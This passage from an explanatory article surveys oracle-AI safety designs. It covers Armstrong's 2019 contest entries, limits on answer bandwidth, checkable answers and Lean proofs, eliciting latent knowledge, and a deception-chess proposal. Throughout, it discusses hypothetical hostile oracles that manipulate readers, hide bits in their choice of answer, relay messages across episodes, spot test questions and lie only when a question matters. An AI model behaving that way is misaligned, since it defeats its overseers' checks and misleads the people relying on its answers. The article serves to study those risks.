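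Other entries allowed far more bits than their authors seem to have noticed. Wei Dai proposed asking a low-bandwidth oracle which neighbourhoods to evacuate before the next natural disaster, and allowed any set of neighbourhoods as the answer. A city with 30 neighbourhoods has more than a billion such sets, so the answer carries 30 bits, far too many for the bound on risk to be useful. The city could reduce this to 5 bits by writing 32 evacuation plans in advance and having the oracle choose one.

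Some LessWrong readers worried about what an oracle might do while working out an answer. An oracle trying to be certain that 1 + 1 = 2 might try to seize more computers to check for an error in arithmetic. One reader suggested adding "consuming no more than 100 kWh of energy" to each question. Others replied that any action eventually affects more energy than that, and that 100 kWh might be enough to build a second system to finish the work. It seems safer to limit power and computing time from outside the box, because the limit then doesn't depend on how the oracle interprets the question.

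### Why a correct answer may not be a good one

In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found accuracy hard to define. An answer can be correct and yet be too literal, too simplified or only a probability. If a hospital asks how ward 6 can get through next month without a death, "Close ward 6" would work but takes the question too literally. The simplified answer "Compound 417 is safe" may be true for almost everybody and still mislead a doctor whose patient has a rare gene.

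Answers that give only a probability are a subtler problem. If 5% of the group's compounds work, an oracle that gives every compound a 5% chance is right on average but doesn't help the group choose between them. A proper scoring rule partly solves this. Under squared error, answering 5% every time gives an average loss of 0.0475 per compound, while an oracle that gave 100% to the compounds that work and 0% to the rest would have no loss. But the rule doesn't reward an oracle for giving reasons or for identifying which measurement would change the estimate.

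A list of permitted answers prevents badly worded answers because people write the answers themselves. The hard part is then designing a reward that expresses what they want. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that people may not need to spell this out, since a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out their aim from how they are likely to judge the result. People could then ask questions where they can recognise a good outcome but can't define one. However, this approach also rewards the oracle for whatever the judges will like. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, commenting on *The NP genie*, pointed out that the plans that would solve climate change are not the same as the plans people think would solve it. He suggested then asking for an argument that the plan is a bad idea.

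Questions about what people ought to do have no outcome to score, but a forecast can sometimes replace them. One contest entrant gave the example of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, in which 99 randomly chosen citizens heard evidence on abortion and then voted. The government would ask a counterfactual oracle how the members will vote, instead of whether abortion should be legal. After an erasure, the assembly would meet as planned and a program would compare the votes with the forecast. The entrant claimed only that the assembly's view after time and discussion was a fair stand-in for what a wise person would do, not that it would be right.

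### The contest of 2019

Armstrong announced the contest on 31 July 2019 and gave entrants until the end of August. He offered $1,000 in prizes, with $350 for the best entry for each design, counterfactual and low-bandwidth, and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Entrants could post as many questions as they liked as public comments, and anyone could criticise them. Dai, commenting on Armstrong's reminder, *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* (2019), suggested that future contests also reserve money for people who find flaws. Critics ultimately received $200 of the $300, according to Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (June 2020). The largest share, $150, was for discovering that a series of oracles could relay messages back from a distant future.

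#### Predicting what people would have written

Dai won the counterfactual prize for a group of related entries. In the first, researchers ask the oracle to predict the best posts that will appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, during some future period. If the draw erases the answer, people write and vote as usual, and a program later measures how closely the predicted posts resemble the most popular ones. Armstrong thought the best entries of this kind sped up difficult human work by having the oracle report what people would have achieved.

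Dai noted that the oracle might write text that exploits flaws in a learned program for measuring resemblance, in which case the researchers would need a simpler one. If the oracle is unsure which of several posts will become popular, a bland text that somewhat resembles all of them could also score better than a full prediction of any one. To reduce the risk of posts planted by a hostile AI, Dai suggested having the oracle predict posts on a private forum inside a trusted research team.

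His more general version would have the oracle predict articles in a future newspaper, partly to warn of disasters. Dai saw that it would miss the worst ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack that destroys the scoring program. The oracle can earn a reward only if the program survives, so it predicts the newspapers that would appear in the other 90% of cases, and people who read about a quiet month may feel safer than they are. Discussion of a similar entry produced a partial remedy. A failed attack leaves the program running, so the oracle can still be rewarded for predicting one, and people can treat any forecast of a failed attack as a warning that an attack might succeed.

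#### Predicting crime

Dai shared the low-bandwidth prize for the entry "Pre-Crime 2". In it, the police ask the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime under way or being planned. A permitted answer combines a location on Earth with a kind of place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. The police search there, and if they find enough evidence, they search the suspects more thoroughly. The oracle's reward depends on how serious the crime turns out to be.

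This list would have about 15 trillion possible answers if it divided the Earth's land into 10-metre squares with ten kinds of place in each, so one answer could carry nearly 44 bits. A police force could shorten the list by having the oracle choose among 32 addresses that a judge had already approved for a search.

The reward also needs a penalty for searching innocent people. Suppose one address has a 1% chance of revealing a plot worth 100 points and another has a 90% chance of revealing a burglary worth one. The first has an expected reward of 1 and the second 0.9, so the oracle sends the police to the first address, even though 99 out of 100 such searches find nothing. If the oracle loses a point for each fruitless search, the expected rewards become 0.01 and 0.8, and it chooses the second. The police have to set the size of the penalty by weighing an innocent household's privacy against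 the chance of stopping a massacre, which a forecast can't do for them.

#### Choosing among criticisms of a plan

William_S, the other joint winner, proposed that a team with a plan for building a safe AI list lines of thought that might expose a problem with the plan, such as open questions and possible failures. The oracle picks one. As the funder did with safety projects, the team then spends a fixed period on that line and on a random alternative, and scores the oracle's choice by judging which was more useful. Discovering a fatal flaw counts as very useful.

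This entry easily passes the damage test. If the list has 32 lines of thought, the oracle's answer carries five bits, and a hostile oracle can waste some of the team's time on a criticism the team had thought worth listing. Worse, the team might come away reassured about a plan whose fatal flaw was elsewhere on the list or missing from it.

Scoring is less secure. Someone who submitted a similar idea admitted that it rewards apparent insight, which may not be real. A short period also favours flaws that are quick to find, and team members who know which line the oracle chose may work harder on it. A different entry avoided that bias. The oracle would rank a million possible experiments, and a program would draw three at random. People would run those three and have experts rank the results before learning the oracle's ranking. But the program would then also reveal the oracle's top ten. A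 choice of ten experiments from a million carries nearly 180 bits, so the design was not low-bandwidth.

#### Questions that lead to further questions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, received $50 for combining the counterfactual oracle with *iterated amplification and distillation*, a method in which a person and an AI system answer hard questions together and the system then learns to give the same answers alone. It works as follows:

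1. Someone asks the oracle a question, Q.
2. If the draw erases its answer, a person answers Q instead. That person may put any question except Q to the oracle, and each of these sub-questions has its own draw.
3. A program measures how far the oracle's hidden answer is from the person's. That distance is the oracle's penalty.

In Hubinger's notation, M is the oracle, H(Q|M) is the answer of a person with access to it, and d measures the distance between two answers. The penalty is

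d(H(Q|M), M(Q))

The oracle learns to say at once what a person would have said after consulting it. People who consult the improved oracle should then give better answers, which the oracle can learn too.

Dai asked whether it was safe to put sub-questions to the oracle after an erasure, while the main answer was still waiting for its score. The oracle might answer them in a way that made the person's final answer easier to predict. Hubinger considered rewarding the oracle only if the draws also erased the answers to all the sub-questions. With an erasure rate of 1% and two sub-questions, this would happen for one main question in a million. Dai pointed out that people would also have to work through the whole tree of questions by hand, and that the tree grows exponentially.

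Another commenter found a more direct way for the oracle to cheat. It could answer every question with an argument so convincing that anyone who read it would repeat it as their own answer. The person's answer to the main question would then match the oracle's hidden answer exactly, so the penalty would be zero.

Christiano, who won $50 for his critique, thought that Dai's worry either did not arise or was not specific to this entry. If each oracle cares only about its own question, it has no reason to help with another. If it cares about more than that, every counterfactual oracle has the same problem. More generally, he objected to people concluding that an oracle won't manipulate anyone because manipulation doesn't increase its reward. That reasoning assumes the trained system is trying to obtain the reward. Christiano wanted people to argue about selection instead, by describing what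 kinds of system are possible and showing that training will find one with the desired property.

Hubinger's next attempted fix supports this objection. He subtracted from each oracle's penalty the average penalty of the others in the same tree, so that they could not gain by working together. But the amount subtracted does not depend on the oracle's own answer, and he acknowledged that ordinary training, which adjusts parameters according to how the answer changes the penalty, would not change. The new formula therefore changes what an ideal reward-maximiser would do but not the system that training produces. The same doubt applies to the winning entries, because the contest rules described oracles by what they are motivated to do.

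### Spending a small budget

With a query budget, some good questions are more useful than others. Suppose the research group has eight inhaler designs, exactly one of which works, and must choose one to manufacture. A random choice has a 1/8 chance of being right.

The group could halve the number of remaining designs with each question, starting with "Is it one of designs 1 to 4?" An honest oracle's answers leave four designs, then two, then one. Or the group could ask about a single design each time, starting with "Is it design 1?" The answer is "yes" one time in eight. Otherwise the group picks from the remaining seven, so its overall chance of picking the right design after one question is 1/8 + (7/8 × 1/7) = 1/4.

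| Questions asked | Chance of success if each question halves the field | Chance of success if each question names one design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 |

The group can check the answer to "Is it design 1?" by building design 1 and trying it. To check the answer to "Is it one of designs 1 to 4?", it may have to build all four. If the group has only one question, either kind gives it a 1/4 chance of finding the working design. With two questions, asking about single designs lowers its chance by 1/8 compared with asking about half the remaining designs each time, and with three questions, by 1/2. The gap grows with the number of candidates. Ten halving questions would identify one working compound among 1,024, while ten questions that each name a compound would raise the group's chance only to 11 in 1,024, or about 1%.

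How much the group should give up to get answers it can check depends on how far it trusts the oracle. If each halving answer has an independent 90% chance of being right, all three are right 73% of the time, which is still better than the 1/2 chance of success from naming designs. If the group checks everything it learns by naming designs, the two methods are equally likely to succeed when each halving answer is about 79% reliable. A hostile oracle can make the halving method fail every time with a single lie.

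The oracle saves the group work, though, only if some answers go unchecked. Without an oracle, the group could test three designs and, if they all failed, guess among the other five, which would also give it a 1/2 chance. Spot checks therefore make more sense here than full ones.

Dropping the yes-or-no format may be better. If the permitted list contains all eight names, the group can ask "Which design works?" and test the reply with a single trial. One name out of eight carries three bits, the same as three yes-or-no answers, and the upper limit on the risk of disaster is 8δ either way. This assumes that exactly one design works. If several worked and the group wanted the best, one trial would show only that the named design worked.

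### Who decides what to ask

A reader of *The NP genie* who wanted to know which charities do the most good also listed less admirable questions, including ones asking for a stranger's credit card number and the passwords to several email accounts. These questions are precise, and their answers are quick to verify, don't make themselves true, and don't harm the person asking. In Armstrong's contest, Dai entered a "hacking/phishing assistant" that would predict how a target would respond to a message. After an erasure, the operators would actually send the message to score the prediction. The damage test therefore has to count harm to anyone, whether it comes from the answer or from scoring it. People who stand to gain from an answer are badly placed to apply the test to their own questions.

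It hardly matters if an investor with £1,000 chooses an oracle's questions alone, because she knows what she wants to find out and bears most of the risk. A single owner is a worse choice when strangers bear the risk, because the owner then decides for them what probability of disaster to accept.

A committee can catch mistakes that one person misses, but its voting rule matters. Suppose each of five members has an independent 50% chance of noticing that a question is dangerous. If any one of them can veto it, the question gets through about 3% of the time. If rejecting it takes three votes, it gets through half the time. Vetoes also block some harmless questions, which seems acceptable when only a few questions can be asked anyway. The members should approve the list of questions as a whole. If each member picks four of 20 questions separately, nobody may notice that two of the answers will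 together shut down both of a hospital's generators.

Some questions need a public body because only a state has the legal power to act on the answers. One example is Dai's winning contest entry on crime, which he described as a way to run a "minimally intrusive police state". A state has the most power to misuse the answers too, so the police force that benefits from the searches should not approve the questions. Public bodies are slow, and publishing their questions can cause problems. A workable division would be for public rules to forbid certain kinds of question, a committee to approve a list of questions, and the owner to ask only those. The contest did not require entrants to say who would approve their questions.

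#### Asking the oracle what to ask

One way to choose a question is to ask the oracle which question is best. In *The Paradox of the Question*, Markosian (1997) tells a story in which an angel offers to answer one question truthfully for a conference of philosophers, who struggle to decide what to ask. Sider (1997), in *On the Paradox of the Question*, discusses their attempt to avoid this difficulty by asking for the best question together with its answer. Aaronson repeats the standard joke about such requests, in which a sage replies that the best question is the one just asked and its answer is the one now being given. Sider measures how good a question is by how much humanity would benefit from having it answered, and by that measure the sage's reply can't be true, because nobody benefits from it.

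Asking an untrustworthy oracle which questions to ask is dangerous as well as awkward. When an entrant in *Contest* proposed asking for an ordered list of questions, a commenter replied that this restores the continuity between episodes that resets and episodic rewards are supposed to remove. The oracle's answer today would determine what people ask tomorrow. If it can choose the next yes-or-no question from a list of 32, the choice and the reply together make 64 possible sequences instead of two, so the upper limit on the risk is 32 times as high. Verifying the replies would not solve this, because a hostile oracle could pick questions whose true answers lead people where it wants. Armstrong also asked how anyone would score such a list if nobody saw it.

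One entry gets some of the benefit while leaving the choice with people. The users of a counterfactual oracle commit to a plan in case the draw erases its answer: they will wait a week, then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle predicts that message and is rewarded only for matching what they write. The message might contain the location of an earthquake or the outline of a scientific paper, depending on what the users wish they had known. As with any long predicted text, its real author might be a hostile system.

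### What a question gives away

An oracle that can infer what people want from an incomplete description can also learn about them from the questions they ask. A list of eight inhaler designs reveals what the group is working on, and the order of its questions reveals which designs it favours. Operators can reduce this by asking a fixed set of questions every month, whether or not anything has happened. The oracle then learns nothing from the fact that they asked, but the group uses part of its budget on answers it doesn't need.

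The choice of question also affects how much background knowledge the oracle needs. One contest entrant wanted an oracle to guess forgotten passwords to Bitcoin wallets for a share of the money. If the oracle could break the encryption, it would need little more than the wallet's address. If it had to guess how the owner thinks, it would need access to a lot of internet data, which the entrant considered risky. When two questions are equally useful, it makes sense to ask the one the oracle can answer without knowing about people.

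The public can also learn from the questions themselves. If a regulator asks whether a particular bank will suffer a run in March and the press finds out, depositors may withdraw their money before anyone has seen an answer. A public body could publish such questions after a delay, so that people could hold the body to account without the disclosure starting a run.

### Questions with known answers

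A reader of *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* suggested starting with questions whose answers people already know. The oracle could not tell a test from a real request, so it would have to answer honestly every time or risk discovery. Suppose ten of a group's 20 questions are tests, placed at random. A single lie then has a 50% chance of falling on a test, and with two lies, the chance that at least one does is 76%. Rare lies are harder to catch, since an oracle that lies once in 100 answers would pass 20 tests 82% of the time.

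A test adds little danger, since the group already knows the answer and can stop if the reply is wrong, but it uses up a question. If the group can ask only three halving questions about the eight inhalers, using one as a test reduces the chance of finding the right design from 1 to 1/2. Tests are therefore easier to justify when the group can ask many questions.

Test questions also work only if the oracle doesn't recognise them, which is doubtful for a very capable system. "What is 1 + 1?" is obviously a test, and so is any problem whose solution is in the oracle's knowledge store. An oracle with a hidden aim could answer all of these correctly and lie only when a question plainly matters.

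Results that nobody has published make better tests. James Miller's contest entry uses 100 mice that had various cancers and received various treatments five years earlier, with a record of how long each one lived. The oracle writes a program that predicts a mouse's lifespan from a description of its cancer and treatment. After an erasure, an automatic checker runs the program on the 100 mice and scores it on accuracy and brevity. Brevity counts so that the oracle does not submit itself as the program.

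The experiment is already over, so the episode can last minutes even though the results took years to collect. This suits the scoring test well, but it limits the questions to treatments that somebody has tried, and a program that does well on those may fail on a new one. Operators who reset the oracle can ask about the same mice again as long as they keep the records out of its knowledge store.

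## Answers that can be checked

The mouse records work as a test only because somebody had already collected the results. For some questions, people can check an answer that nobody knew before, and checking it takes far less effort than finding it. A question is checkable if people can verify its answer without trusting the system that gave it. If the check is sound, any answer that passes is correct, whatever the oracle's goals.

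Suppose someone asks an oracle for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 1,022,117. The simplest way to find them is to divide by each prime number in turn. The first that works is 1,009, the 169th prime, so the search takes 169 divisions. If the oracle replies "1,009 and 1,013", checking the reply takes one multiplication:

1,009 × 1,013 = 1,009,000 + 13,117 = 1,022,117

For a 14-digit number, the same search could take more than 660,000 divisions, while the check would still be a single multiplication.

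The check catches wrong answers, but it doesn't reveal when an oracle has found the factors and reports that it found none. It also leaves the oracle a choice when several answers are correct. The number 720,720 has 119 such pairs of factors, so an oracle asked for one pair could encode nearly seven bits of information in its choice. Asking for all the prime factors in increasing order removes that choice, because every number has only one such list. A correct answer can still do harm, for instance if the number protects a bank's encrypted messages.

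### Five kinds of answer, from easiest to hardest to check

| Answer | How people check it | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization | Multiply the factors | The factors are correct | Whether they are prime, if that matters |
| Formal proof | Run a program that checks every step | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what people meant |
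| Program with tests | Run it on chosen inputs | It works on those inputs | What it does on all the others |
| Forecast | Wait and score it | How accurate a series of forecasts was | Whether the next one is honest |
| Policy recommendation | Try it and judge the result | What happened under that policy | What another policy would have done, and which result is better |

Tests of a program, like random checks of an oracle's answers, can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a program calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight, age and kidney function, each of which can take 1,000 values, giving a billion combinations. If the program gives a lethal dose for one of them, a million random tests have a 0.1% chance of finding it. A formal proof that the program never exceeds the maximum safe dose would cover every combination. According to *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*,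 such a proof is often harder to construct than the software itself, so industry uses formal proofs mostly for hardware and critical systems.

A single probability forecast is hard to check. If an oracle gives a compound a 30% chance of working and the trial succeeds, the forecast may still have been honest. With 100 forecasts of 30%, researchers can check whether about 30 come true, but an oracle could pass this check and still give a deliberately false forecast for the one compound that affects its goals.

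Policy recommendations are even harder to check. If a health ministry merges its hospitals' record systems, nobody will see what would have happened if it had kept them separate. The ministry could check part of the recommendation by first merging the systems in a few randomly chosen regions, but no trial can settle how much privacy to give up for faster treatment.

### Mathematical software as a narrow oracle

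Answers to mathematical questions are the easiest to check. In 2017, *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* proposed studying existing mathematical software as a primitive kind of oracle. The paper uses the term *domain-specific oracle* for a system that answers questions in only one field, perhaps as a component of a larger AI system. A computer algebra system such as Mathematica solves equations and works out integrals, and a theorem prover checks that a general claim follows from axioms. The paper argued that consumer question-answering systems of the time, such as IBM's Watson, varied too much in design for rigorous safety analysis.

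Computer algebra systems make mistakes because they combine many separate algorithms behind one interface. In one of the paper's examples, a system simplifies a fraction before solving an equation, so it reports x = 1 as a solution even though the original expression is undefined there. The same error can occur with (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0, where cancelling gives x − 1 = 0, but substituting x = 1 into the original gives 0/0.

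The other example is an integral. Asked for ∫xⁿ dx, the system returns

xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)

which is right for every n except −1, where the formula divides by zero. The correct answer there is the natural logarithm of x. Setting n = −1 before integrating therefore gives a different result from setting it afterward.

A mathematician would probably notice either mistake. In a calculation of a thousand steps, an early one could spoil everything after it, and a hostile AI that knew about the flaw could build an argument that relied on it. The paper describes four ways to combine computer algebra with theorem proving:

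- Build the prover on top of the algebra system, which leaves the prover exposed to the algebra system's errors.
- Create a common language in which the two can exchange mathematics.
- Build a bridge between a particular pair of systems.
- Build the algebra system inside a prover, which then proves that each simplification is correct.

Researchers used a bridge to prove that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upward. The prover Isabelle set up the argument that the claim holds at 5 and that, if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Maple, an algebra system, expanded (n + 1)⁵. Neither could complete the proof alone, but the combined proof is only as reliable as Maple's algebra. The HOLCAS system avoids this weakness by taking the fourth approach. The disadvantage is that somebody would have to redo the many hundreds of person-years of work that went into existing algebra systems.

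The paper also suggests easier remedies. Experts could list the known weaknesses of each algorithm, and software could attach a rough confidence label to any step that uses it. Users could put the same question to two independently built systems, though agreement is weaker evidence if both make the same mistake when cancelling fractions. A proof checker designed for the combined system would be better, because checking a proof usually takes much less computing than finding it.

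The main obstacle in 2017 was the labour of writing formal proofs, which was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, according to Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). AI systems now do much of that work. One example is OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and that formalizing and checking it took another 17.

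### What a proof checker certifies

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

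Lean's *kernel*, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, whoever wrote it. One library listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean projects, accepts work from AI agents because the kernel rechecks each contribution, so even a hostile agent could not get a false proof accepted. Users still have to check that a proof adds no axioms of its own and never uses the keyword "sorry", which lets Lean skip an unproved step.

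#### Whether the statement says what people meant

The kernel does not check whether a formal statement expresses what its readers care about. Suppose a hospital wants proof that its pharmacy software never dispenses more vials than are in stock. Someone writes this in Lean as "stock minus vials dispensed is never below zero" and represents both quantities as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean defines subtraction on natural numbers so that 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement is therefore true of any pharmacy software, including software that dispenses five vials from a stock of three. The kernel will accept the proof, but the proof gives the hospital no evidence that its software works correctly.

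People still have to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, but these are usually far shorter than the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release from August 2026, which contained ten results in 249 pages. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorems are true can concentrate on the statements and rely on Lean to check the proofs. Another project on Reservoir uses AI reviewers to look for statements that are empty or do not match the intended mathematics.

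The Navier–Stokes result shows why the exact statement matters. It describes a fluid that starts at rest and a smooth outside force that makes the fluid's speed grow without limit in finite time. The Rundown AI notes that the official prize problem permits such a force in two of its four accepted versions. Mathematicians need to judge whether the proof meets every condition of those versions.

#### Whether the written argument is correct

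A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof, which claimed that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. Putting x = 0 into both sides exposes the mistake, since p(0) is 1 and the claimed factorization gives −1. The chatbot found the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. The Lean proof showed that the theorem was true, although the argument the chatbot had been given was wrong.

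An AI revises its translation of a written proof until Lean accepts it, which encourages it to replace bad steps with good ones. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, Bastounis and colleagues found a written lemma that controls a function's first *m* derivatives (its rates of change) using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs *m* + 5. They also found a bound that the paper and the code state and prove differently. They say the Lean code does not confirm the written proof, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

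The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only needs to know that the theorem holds, but it does matter to anyone who builds on a lemma from the paper. With an oracle, the safest course is to rely only on statements that the kernel has checked and to treat the accompanying prose as unverified.

An oracle can also influence its readers through the prose. It can do the same with a formal proof, because one theorem can have many valid proofs and the oracle can choose among them. If people need only the theorem, the checker can report "valid" and delete the proof before anyone reads it. The Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory, works this way.

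#### What the unformalized papers show

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the October release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. The 2017 paper had warned that errors could spread this way in computer algebra. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some of them to repair proofs, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, which is a minimum for the share with problems because outsiders had barely begun to read the papers.

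According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said its own audit had found the errors, and a representative said the company had published about half the results without full verification. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected that most results would be correct or fixable but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Without them, it is hard to judge how often the model's unchecked arguments are sound.

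An earlier challenge, First Proof, gives a rough idea of how often confident AI proofs are wrong. In early 2026, mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems. AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently offered proofs of all ten, and two survived expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. The October model was newer and apparently much stronger, so its error rate is probably lower, but readers still cannot tell a sound proof from a plausible one without working through it.

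That work is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in number theory. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified papers first. Putting verified answers first would also be sensible for people using an oracle, because experts would then spend their limited time on statements whose proofs are known to work.

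Outsiders also need access to a proof to check it. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a result on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* reported that Lean had confirmed the results announced that day. While the proof is private, anyone who accepts that report is trusting OpenAI, because they cannot check the proof themselves.

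### Chess advice from a friend or an enemy

Most advice is harder to check than a proof, and people have to use their own limited judgement to decide how far to follow it. Miller and colleagues propose a chess experiment to study this decision. The player would be an AI program with less computing power than its oracle, and it would be told only how likely the oracle is to be friendly or hostile.

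Blind trust in an oracle can be reasonable in some simple games. Suppose one of eight doors hides a prize, and the oracle knows which. If the oracle is friendly with probability p, following its advice wins with probability p. If a hostile oracle always names an empty door, picking one of the other seven wins with probability (1 − p)/7. Following the advice is better whenever p is above 1/8. For example, a player should follow an oracle that is hostile 80% of the time, because a 20% chance of winning is better than the 12.5% from a random guess.

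A chess player who is about to lose may likewise accept almost any advice. Miller and colleagues want to avoid such cases because they reveal little about how well the player judges advice. They would make hostile oracles common enough that a player who always obeys the oracle does worse than one who always ignores it. To do better than either, a player must tell good advice from bad.

Training would involve four programs: the player, the two kinds of oracle and an opponent. The opponent would learn by playing against itself, with no information about the oracles. This is because people would first ask a real oracle about nature, rather than about a rival who expects them to consult one. The researchers would adjust the computing power of the player and the opponent to make them equally strong without advice, so that any change in the player's results would come from the oracle.

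The main measurement is the minimum probability that the oracle is friendly at which the player will consider its advice. A threshold of 40% would be a worse result for oracles in general than one of 20%.

If a hostile oracle suggests an obvious blunder, the player stops listening. If it gives good advice first to win trust, the player may reach a position too strong for any later trick to spoil. A friendly oracle has to prove its intentions, although a hostile one could copy anything it says. It may have to recommend weaker moves that the player can understand, because its best moves look strange. A stronger adviser therefore helps less when the player relies more on understanding the advice as a check.

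A chess player with access to an endgame database could check any suggested move once at most six pieces remain, because these databases give the correct play for every such position. No such database exists for the middle of the game, so comparing the two stages would show how much a perfect check helps.

Miller and colleagues suggest a variant in which friendly and hostile oracles both advise the player and criticise each other's suggestions. A hostile oracle would then need moves that survive an expert's objections, which should be harder to find than moves that merely look good.

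The 2020 paper is a proposal. In 2023, members of LessWrong played a few informal games of deception chess, which follows a similar plan, with stronger human players as the honest and dishonest advisers. These games are weak evidence about machines trained to deceive, because there were few of them and the advisers were people.

### When nobody can check the answer

People may never learn whether the answers to some questions were true, whereas a chess player eventually finds out whether she has won. Suppose the research group trains a system to predict every instrument reading in a trial of compound 417. To predict well, the system may infer that the compound is damaging some patients' livers, even when their scans look normal, because the damage alters other readings in ways that no doctor can interpret. The group would like to ask which patients have liver damage, but may be unable to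 check the answer.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting a system to report what it knows when people cannot verify its reports. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, set it out in 2021. The difficulty appears as soon as the group tries to train a *reporter*, a component that reads the system's internal signals and answers questions in plain language. Doctors supply the correct answers for training. Two very different reporters could fit them:

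| Patient | Doctors' conclusion | Reporter that states what the system knows | Reporter that predicts the doctors' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy liver, normal scan | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy |
| Damaged liver, damage visible on scan | Damaged | Damaged | Damaged |
| Damaged liver, normal scan | Healthy | Damaged | Healthy |

The first two kinds of patient cannot separate the reporters, because both reporters always answer correctly about them. If the training data includes any patients of the third kind, the doctors will have labelled them healthy, so training penalises the honest reporter for answering correctly.

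Better tests help up to a point. If the group takes liver samples, the doctors can correct many of their labels, and training will then rule out a reporter that predicts what doctors would conclude from a scan alone. But a reporter that predicts what they would conclude from a scan and a sample would still pass, and it would give different answers from an honest reporter about any damage that samples miss.

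As another partial check, the group could ask related questions, such as whether the liver is damaged, whether it will recover and whether the patient should stop taking 417, and look for contradictions. This would expose a careless reporter. But the doctors' beliefs are mostly consistent even when wrong, so a reporter that predicts them would be mostly consistent too.

Training may favour whichever reporter is easier to learn. If the system represents liver damage much as doctors do, reading off that representation could be easier than modelling the doctors. If it represents the body in terms no doctor would recognise, translating them could be harder than predicting what a doctor would say, especially if the system learned a lot about doctors from its training data. The Scientist AI separates observations from claims, which is meant to favour the honest answer.

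Researchers can test such methods by withholding knowledge from the people who train the reporter. They could take liver samples from 200 patients, keep the results secret, and have the reporter trained on conclusions that doctors drew from scans alone. They could then score the reporter on the patients whose scans had misled the doctors. Wrong answers would show that the method had failed, while right answers would be encouraging, though the reporter might still fail on damage that the samples could not detect.

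## What the limits cost in usefulness

In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could still do harm. Alice meets each objection with another safeguard, and each safeguard removes a possible use of the system. The last column of the table below applies her steps to the research group with its lung-disease compounds.

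| Alice's safeguard | Danger it addresses | What the research group loses |
|---|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions | A faulty goal could lead it to act on the world | Experiments that the AI runs itself |
| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link, inside three layers of simulation | It might find a way to exploit its hardware | Direct access to laboratory instruments |
| It learns nothing about people | It could manipulate its readers | Advice on which treatments patients will keep taking |
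| It sends a few bits, at a fixed time | Long answers and their timing could carry messages | Explanations and plans |
| It writes proofs of theorems chosen beforehand, and a checker outputs 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it | Even a choice between two policies could steer people towards a hostile AI | Every question about compounds, patients or trials |

Bob agrees that the last version might work, but he calls it useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, has a proof. Bob asks how that would save the world. He says that if MIRI had owned such a box from the start, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own field would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month, because its researchers spend most of their time thinking up theorems and rarely know in advance which one they want to prove. Alice then proposes letting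 the system suggest theorems. Bob objects that suggestions about AI design would give it ample opportunity to influence future AIs.

### Whether a safe system must stop unsafe ones

Bob's verdict depends on four premises:

1. Other groups will build unsafe superintelligent systems if nobody stops them.
2. A safe system is worth building only if it can stop them.
3. The only answers that could do so are plans or designs that people cannot fully check.
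4. A system with the wrong goals would use such an answer to serve those goals.

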